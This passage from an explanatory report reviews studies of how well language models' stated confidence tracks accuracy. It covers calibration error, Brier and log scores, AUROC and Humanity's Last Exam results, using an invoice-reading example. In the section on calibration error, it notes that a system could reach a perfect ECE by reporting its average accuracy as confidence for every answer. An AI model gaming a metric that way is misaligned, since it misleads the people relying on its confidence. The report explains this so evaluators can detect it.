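*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. Each model returned a short answer and a confidence in one JSON record. In a second call, the model gave the probability that this answer was true. The researchers call this P(True), but it is a second stated confidence, because the model wrote the number. In three more calls, the model answered the question from scratch, and the agreement score was the share of these answers that matched the original.

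The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement of three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
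| Average of agreement and confidence stated with the answer | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement between repeats did worst for both models. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. Three repeats also allow only four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many right and wrong answers tie.

Meyer and colleagues then asked about the same answers with two other prompts. One asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability of being wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. The scores differed from the confidence in the second call by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between four and nine of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a company using that threshold would have treated them differently although the answers hadn't changed. Sonnet ran with the provider's default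 randomness, so some of its changes may be due to chance rather than the new wording.

The team also checked by hand every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were right, and the team dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. These corrections matter because a confident right answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. The team did not check the answers marked right, so any wrong answers that the scoring had accepted would have gone unnoticed.

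Another test used 100 claims from short biographies written by DeepSeek. The average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90.

A hundred questions settle very little when the models get so few wrong. AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, so each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of the score. If one error moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.11, more than the difference between the two kinds of stated confidence for either model. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is larger and appears in both models, so it is better supported. But four unanimous errors out of nine are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 70%. The researchers acknowledge having too few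 errors to show that any two methods perform equally well.

### Larger comparisons

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods on four models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their models reasoned before answering, and the sampling methods used five answers per question. The AUROC scores on TriviaQA, the source of Meyer and colleagues' questions, were much closer together:

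| Model | Stated confidence, one answer | Semantic entropy, five answers | Stated confidence averaged over five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did better than a single stated confidence for both Qwen models on all three open-ended datasets, but worse for GPT-5-mini on two of the three. Combining the two kinds of signal generally worked better than either alone. The average AUROC across the models and open-ended datasets was 0.72 for a single stated confidence, 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.81 for stated confidence averaged over the five answers. Having the model list several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 1, raised the average for a single call to 0.77.

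Podolak and Verma report the result most favourable to sampling. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while semantic entropy over ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.88. But sampling used about 14 times as many tokens. When the model reasoned for about 200 tokens, which made token use similar, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.72 overall and to 0.84 on factual questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.89.

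Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty to draw on, and has to explore alternative answers before it can state its confidence. The probes described above complicate this conclusion. If a classifier can estimate semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer, those activations contain some information about uncertainty before any exploration. The model may not use that information when it writes a confidence number.

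Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, covered far more models (80) but left out sampling because it takes so much computation. They found that having a second model rate hedging words such as "probably" worked better than either stated numbers or token probabilities. This method can't be used on a record that contains only a vendor, a date and a total, because the record has no hedging words.

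Results on invoices are more relevant to the Lindqvist case, and they are poor for all the methods. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields. The AUROC was 0.692 for stated confidence, 0.705 for the token probabilities of the value and 0.744 for agreement among five readings. Jin and colleagues also used five readings, with two models on three sets of documents. Stated confidence did slightly better than agreement in four of the six combinations and slightly worse in the other two, and no score was above 0.74.

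Kumar attributes the weakness to the source of the errors. A blurred scan or an ambiguous layout can produce a wrong value that the model still writes with high probability. Kumar trained a classifier to combine the model's own signals with image quality, text-recognition scores and a second, differently structured reading of the page. This classifier reached 0.928.

The studies differ in their models, prompts and material, so they don't establish one best method. Sampling has a clear advantage for weaker models and for models that answer without reasoning. With stronger models, that advantage often shrinks or disappears. A company could pay for five or ten calls and get a worse confidence estimate than the number the model writes in a single call.

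### Why repeated answers can share an error

Sampling detects errors that depend on chance. If the model sometimes reads the Lindqvist total as 1,250 and sometimes as 1.25, repeated readings reveal the problem. But if it always reads the point as a decimal point, all ten readings return 1.25. Agreement is then 1.0 and semantic entropy is zero, which are the best possible scores, even though the answer is wrong. Repeating the call changes only the random choice of tokens, not the scan, the prompt or the model's training. Jin and colleagues give this as the reason agreement did no better than stated confidence on their documents.

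Such errors are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions for a graduate course assignment. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Of these high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but no more accurate.

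Part of this agreement came from the order of the options, because the models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Ding also notes that a few questions seem to have ambiguous or wrong reference answers, which would make the error rate look higher than it is.

Asking a different company's model helps less than expected. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 15 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. Ding suggests that models may share misconceptions from similar training data, although faulty questions would produce the same pattern.

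Reasoning can strengthen the effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. The models made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect by asking the same question again.

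Agreement can do worse than guessing on errors that a model repeats consistently, according to work by Tan and colleagues cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026). This happens because a wrong answer that the model gives every time scores 1.0, which ranks it above a right answer that varies occasionally and scores perhaps 0.8.

Disagreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer. If a model reads an invoice ten times and returns two different totals, at least one of them must be wrong, and a person should check the page. Ten identical totals show only that the model is consistent.

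## How can one test whether the numbers mean anything?

To test a system's confidence numbers, one needs a set of its answers, the confidence it gave each, and a record of which were right. The same tests work whichever method produced the numbers.

Suppose a company runs its system on 100 invoices whose totals it already knows. The system gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of these (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of these (60%) are right. In all, 69 answers are right.

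### Calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and draws one point for each bin, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. In the example, the 40 totals give a point on the diagonal, at 0.6 and 60%. The other 60 give a point below it, at 0.9 and 75%, which means the system is overconfident on those answers.

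*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses diagrams with error bars of ±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/m), where a is the accuracy in a bin and m is the number of answers in it. For the 60 totals, the bar runs from 64% to 86%. A confidence of 90% lies outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

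```
ECE = Σ (m / n) × |a − c|
```

Here n is the total number of answers, c is the average confidence in a bin, and the sum runs over all bins. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60|, or 0.09. Some benchmarks report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. This gives large gaps more weight. In the example, the RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.15²), or about 0.116.

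Both measures depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.79, of which 70% are right, and another 50 with a confidence of 0.71, of which 80% are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. With 15 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.09. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated confidence, uses ten bins, while *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a test of decision models, uses 15. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 50.

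Calibration error also does not measure how accurate the answers are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If a model that is always right reported the same confidence, its error would be 100%.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

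```
Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (p − y)²
```

In the example, each of the 45 right totals at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, each of the 24 right totals adds 0.16, and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.36. The sum is 22.2, and dividing it by the 100 totals gives a Brier score of 0.222.

Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right, and the system reports p. The expected loss is

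```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A system therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

The loss would not have this property if it were the plain distance between p and y instead of the square. The expected loss would then be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, the expected loss would fall steadily from 0.75 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 1, so the best report would be 100% instead of 75%.

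The logarithmic score is also proper. It averages −ln p for right answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones, which gives 0.662 in the example. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The loss for a wrong answer is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.99 and infinite at 1, whereas the Brier loss never exceeds 1. Sharma and colleagues cap the logarithmic loss at 9.21 by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

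ECE is not a proper scoring rule in this sense, because a system can get a perfect ECE without reporting the true probabilities. If the system writes 0.69 beside all 100 totals, ECE is 0, even though 75% of the totals in one group are correct and 60% in the other. A supplier that promised a low ECE could keep the promise by having its system report its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

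The table compares the original numbers, this constant, and a corrected version of the original numbers that replaces 0.9 with 0.75, the accuracy in that group. The last two rows measure how well the numbers rank the answers.

| | Original (0.9 and 0.6) | Constant (0.69) | Corrected (0.75 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.2085 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.607 |
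| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Errors among the 60 most confident answers | 25% | 31% | 25% |

The Brier score correctly puts the corrected numbers first, which ECE can't do because it scores them the same as the constant. More surprisingly, the constant beats the original numbers, although the original numbers contain some information about which totals are wrong. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Sharma and colleagues also report, explains why. It splits the score into three parts:

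```
Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty
      0.222 =         0.0135 −     0.0054 +      0.2139
```

Uncertainty, 0.69 × 0.31, is the score for always reporting the overall accuracy. Resolution is the improvement from separating groups with different accuracy, and miscalibration is the squared RMS calibration error. With the original numbers, separating the two groups improves the score by 0.0054, but overstating the accuracy of one of them worsens it by 0.0135. The correction removes the miscalibration and keeps the resolution.

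Uncertainty is by far the largest part, so a Brier score mostly reflects how accurate the system is and how hard the questions are. If a system is right 95% of the time and always reports 1.0, its confidence is useless for finding errors, yet its Brier score is 0.05, far better than the corrected invoice reader's. On the four-option questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, someone who guesses blindly and always reports 25% can expect a score of 0.1875, which also beats the corrected invoice reader, although that reader gets 69% of totals right. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between systems that answered the same questions, and even then it helps to look at accuracy separately.

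### Ranking and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one, counting a tie as half:

```
AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs
```

Pairing each of the 69 right totals with each of the 31 wrong ones gives 2,139 pairs. In 720 of them, the right total has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and in 1,059 both have the same confidence. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

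AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays at 0.58 if the system halves them all or if someone corrects 0.9 to 0.75. But after that correction, no total would pass a company's fixed threshold of 0.8.

A risk-coverage curve comes closer to the company's own question, which is how many invoices it can pay without review and how many of those payments will be wrong. For a threshold t:

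```
coverage = answers with confidence of at least t / all answers
risk     = wrong answers among these / answers with confidence of at least t
```

The tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots risk against coverage. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 60% coverage and 25% risk, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 100% coverage and 31% risk. The area under the curve summarises the plot in one number, and lower is better. If the order within each group is random, the area is 0.26 for the original numbers and 0.31 for the constant.

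Sharma and colleagues also report the largest coverage that keeps the risk at or below 5%. For these invoices that coverage is zero, because even the more confident group is wrong a quarter of the time. The curve depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a system that read invoices more accurately would have a lower curve even if its confidence were equally uninformative. Like AUROC, the curve can't show whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

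### Calibration error from chance alone

Even a perfectly calibrated system shows some calibration error in a finite test. Of 40 answers that each have a 0.6 probability of being right, 24 will be right on average, but 21 or 27 would not be unusual. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats both shortfalls and excesses as error, so a chance shortfall in one bin doesn't cancel a chance excess in another.

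Sharma and colleagues measure this floor by simulation and call it the null ECE. They keep the system's confidence numbers and replace the real outcomes with invented ones, marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence. By construction, the result is perfectly calibrated. They calculate ECE for the invented outcomes, repeat this 200 times and take the average. For the 100 invoices, a short Python program is enough:

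```python
import numpy as np

conf = np.array([0.9] * 60 + [0.6] * 40)

def ece(conf, right):
    return sum(np.mean(conf == c) * abs(c - right[conf == c].mean())
               for c in np.unique(conf))

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
null_ece = np.mean([ece(conf, rng.random(100) < conf)
                    for _ in range(10_000)])
```

The null ECE is about 0.043, so the measured ECE of 0.09 is about twice as large. Sharma and colleagues report this ratio for every result. They expect it to be about 1 for a perfectly calibrated system and say it can reach about 1.5 by chance. In the invoice example, a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of 0.09 or more in about 5% of tests, so the evidence of overconfidence is fairly good, but testing another batch of invoices would be worthwhile. The null ECE shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it would be about 0.004 for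 10,000 invoices in the same proportions.

The floor also makes accurate, detailed reporting look worse. With 100 invoices, a system that correctly reports 0.75 for some answers and 0.6 for others has an expected ECE of about 0.05. A system that reports 0.69 every time has an expected ECE of about 0.04, because it has only one bin in which chance can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. A tester who picked the system with the lower ECE would therefore tend to pick the one whose confidence doesn't distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

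RMS calibration error also has a floor. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs, pairs each model's confidence in 398 proofs with the verdicts of an automatic verifier and groups the results into bins of 40. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every proof a confidence of 0.5 would still have an error of about √(0.25/40), or 8 percentage points. Adding proofs would lower this figure only if the bins also grew.

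### The protocol of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark in which AI systems give a confidence number with every answer. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

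The prompt tells the model to respond with an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, each after its own label. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the response with the reference answer. Constrained decoding makes this judge return four fields. An invented example, for a question whose reference answer is 0.5:

```
{
  "extracted_final_answer": "1/2",
  "reasoning": "The reference answer is 0.5, which is the same number.",
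  "correct": "yes",
  "confidence": 85
}
```

The judge's instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for another answer, but allow a small margin of error in numerical answers. If a response gives no confidence, the judge records 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat answers that their software can't read more mildly, scoring them as random guesses with 25% confidence. A model that often leaves out its confidence would look much more overconfident under the exam's rule, and a record that stores only the final 100% wouldn't show why.

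In the first results, eight models got between 2.7% and 13.4% of questions right, with RMS calibration errors between 73% and 89%. The models were severely overconfident on this exam, partly because of how the questions were selected. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model in a preliminary test, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, had got it wrong. A model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions would still look overconfident on a set chosen from the ones it gets wrong.

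#### Comparing a model with random numbers

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on the exam than earlier models. Han and colleagues at Scale checked whether this meant that its confidence was more informative. They kept each model's answers, replaced its confidence with random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, and recalculated the error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
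|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

o3 did not do significantly better than random numbers, and the other three models did far worse. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale, much like the random numbers, and its reliability diagram showed no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. On an exam where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by reporting lower numbers.

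Han and colleagues also ran the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where all of them got about 96% or 97% right. o3 had a calibration error of 24%, against 3% or 4% for the others, because it reported only 84% confidence on average. Its tendency to report lower confidence had improved its calibration on the hard exam but worsened it here. Still, its average confidence was 29 points higher on these problems than on the hard exam, so the numbers contained some information about difficulty.

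The error with random confidence depends on the model's accuracy. Random numbers average 50%, so they are further off for a model that is right 8% of the time than for one that is right 20% of the time. In theory, with accuracy a, the RMS error is

```
√(1/12 + (a − ½)²)
```

This gives 41% for o3 and 51% for o1, a few points above Scale's figures. The calibration errors in the table are also slightly too low. An RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For o1 that difference is 85 points, but Scale reports an error of 83%. Scale's code may leave some answers out of the sum. The comparison should still hold if the same code produced both columns.

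#### The leaderboard in late 2026

In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' page for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second model had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20%, and the third had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51%. The third is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copied some of Scale's results in May 2026.

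The lower calibration error of the top models doesn't show that models now judge their own answers better, because an overconfident model's error falls whenever it gets more answers right, even if its confidence never changes. If a model always reports 95% confidence, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 55% cuts its error from 70% to 40%. The current leader's error is 39%, which it would also get by reporting 94% confidence in every answer.

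A model that is right about half the time would have a calibration error of 29% if its confidence were random. The leader's 39% and Gemini's 51% are worse than that, while the second model's 20% is better. Of the 53 models with a listed calibration error, only three have a lower error than the formula gives for random confidence. For two of those three, including o3, the advantage nearly or completely disappears if Scale's own lower baselines apply.

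A model can have a worse calibration error than random numbers and still rank its answers well, as System A did in the invoice example at the start. The leaderboard lists neither AUROC nor the Brier score, so readers can't tell whether the second model reports lower confidence when it is wrong or just reports lower numbers overall. Anyone with the individual confidence records could calculate both scores in a few lines of code.

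### Errors in the answer key and in grading

All these measures assume that the right answers are known, but some of the reference answers on Humanity's Last Exam are disputed. The organisers told reviewers they did not need to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Before release, Phan and colleagues had experts audit two samples of 200 questions, revising or removing doubtful questions after the first, and estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

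FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, found a higher figure for biology and chemistry, with about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss the old paper or basic concept that confirms an answer. Disagreement also doesn't prove an answer wrong, so the true share of wrong answers remains uncertain. The organisers have since maintained a revised version of the exam, last updated in September 2026.

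Wrong reference answers distort the measurements more as models improve. Suppose 15% of them are wrong. A model that truly gets 10% of questions right would score about 8.5%, a small change compared with a calibration error of 80%. A model that always gave the true answer with full confidence would score 85%, with a calibration error of 15% and a Brier score of 0.15, and would look overconfident without having made a mistake. If all the disputed answers were wrong, the current top model's true accuracy would be about 65% instead of 55%, and up to ten points of its apparent overconfidence would come from errors in the answer key.

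Errors in the answer key also lower measured discrimination, because a right answer that the key marks wrong often has high confidence. System A gave 0.99 to its 80 right totals and 0.95 to its 20 wrong ones, for a perfect AUROC of 1. If the key marks eight of the right totals wrong, the AUROC drops to 0.86. A company also can't verify very high confidence with a careless answer key. If 1% of the totals marked 0.99 are wrong and the key is wrong for 2% of invoices, the measured error rate is about 3%, and most of the apparent errors are faults in the key.

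Automatic grading adds mistakes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge model that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the measured accuracy will on average be 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), or 0.3 + 0.6θ. This makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones worse. A system with 10% accuracy appears to have 36%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%.

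With such a judge, the measured accuracy of the 0.9 group among the 100 invoices would stay at 75%, because the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel at that level. The measured accuracy of the 0.6 group would rise from 60% to 66%, making a perfectly calibrated group look underconfident. ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.114, and AUROC would fall from 0.58 to 0.55.

If the judge's error rates are known, anyone can calculate the true accuracy from the reported accuracy. In this example, it is (reported accuracy − 0.3) / 0.6. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the same answers by hand, and that sample limits how precise the correction can be. To test confidence, the sample should include both answers the judge marked right and answers it marked wrong from every confidence group, since the judge may be more lenient with some groups than with others.

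## How accurate is the confidence that models report?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. This gap is widest on hard questions, and many models state too little confidence on easy ones. The size of the gap depends on the questions, how the tester asks for the model's confidence, and how it is scored, so an overconfidence figure from one study rarely applies to another.

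### Confidence Bench

The 2026 test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues compares the stated confidence of 15 models under the same conditions. The first author wrote its 200 questions without help from a language model and keeps them private, so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each kind:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if it is in a mug with a hole in the bottom and someone turns the mug over
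- calculations in which a single slip leads to a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that nobody can know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each question has four options. The prompt contains instructions to return a JSON record with a letter for the answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for confidence, where 25 means a blind guess. Each model answered the whole set three times.

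Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the study's baseline of 0.1875, the score for blind guessing at 25% confidence. A fairer baseline is a(1 − a), the score a model would have got by reporting its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always reported its accuracy |
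|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leaders, Gemini and Opus 4.6, reached the same score. Gemini got more answers right, but Opus 4.6's confidence numbers improved its score about twice as much as Gemini's did. Opus 4.1 missed the study's baseline but still did better than it would have by reporting the same confidence for every answer. Only the last three models in the table would have done as well or better that way. Flash-Lite reported confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its accuracy hardly differed between low and high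 confidence.

This test is probably easier than reading invoices because it mixes different kinds of questions. A model can raise its score a good deal by recognising that nobody could know the colour of the kiosk and reporting 25%. Invoice totals all look like the same kind of question, so a model can't raise its score this way. Some of the strongest models also got the unknowable questions right far more often than one time in four, so the 25% confidence they reported was too low. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the author intended.

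A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, both lower than any model's. This result comes from only one person, and the reported figures are inconsistent. The volunteer's accuracy averages 66% across the four equally sized categories, but the paper gives 70.5% overall.

### The hard-easy effect

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results. The models returned JSON, and in multiple-choice tests they gave a probability for every option. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

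Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the results varied widely between tests. The figures below are averages over the 11 models.

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
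| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

In the first four tests, accuracy ranges from 59% to 96%, but confidence only from 82% to 92%. In the 1970s, psychologists described the same pattern in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call it the hard-easy effect.

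Simple arithmetic can produce the effect. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence for every invoice total. It is underconfident by 15 points on clean PDF files, where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 40 points on stained receipts, where it gets 40% right. Any confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will show some of this pattern, and Michael and colleagues regard that loose relationship as the simplest explanation for the pattern in people.

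The six tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show what difficulty does by itself. The researchers built LifeEval to isolate it. The model learns that an American of a given sex has reached a given age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability:

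```
P = Σ S(i) × q(i),   for every age i from k − r to k + r
```

Here k is the model's guess and r is the permitted error in years. S(i) is the chance that this person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers compare the stated confidence with P instead of with one person's actual age at death, which removes the luck of individual outcomes.

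For the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

The models differed widely in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this with the slope of overconfidence against lost accuracy. At a slope of 1, confidence stays the same however hard the question is, so each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. At 0, confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

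| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The models' guesses were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the differences in calibration. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty.

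Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for this, and it found strong signs in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751. Claude Sonnet 3.7's good result is therefore more convincing than DeepSeek-R1's. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed all suspicious answers.

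#### What the effect means for other tests

A tester can make the same model look overconfident by choosing hard questions or underconfident by choosing easy ones. The extremes are *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose organisers selected questions that models got wrong, and a school reading test.

Difficulty also depends on the model. The same law school puzzles were easy for o3, which was right 96.5% of the time and reported 81.5% confidence, and hard for Llama 3.1 8B, which was right 33.7% of the time and reported 88.8% confidence. That made o3 underconfident by 15 points and Llama overconfident by 55.

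*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a separate study of 12 models, supports the same conclusion. It compared stated confidence with accuracy, and for every model the gap was larger on hard tasks than on standard ones. The average gap rose from 20 to 42 points. The Claude model in the study went from slight underconfidence (−2.5 points) on standard tasks to overconfidence of almost 20 points on hard ones.

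The study also asked the models about things other than confidence, including how much effort a task would take. On the standard tasks, success rates estimated from the effort ratings were off by 8 points on average, compared with 21 for confidence. But for Claude, the effort ratings underestimated success by 17 points, and the confidence it reported was much closer.

A company that uses AI to read invoices risks being misled if it tests the system only on clean documents. If the system's stated confidence falls too little on poor scans, it will be overconfident on the documents that most need checking, even if it seemed cautious in the test.

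### X-rays and the choice to answer "I don't know"

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests models on medical images. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built its first version from 50 difficult cases and measured only accuracy. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%.

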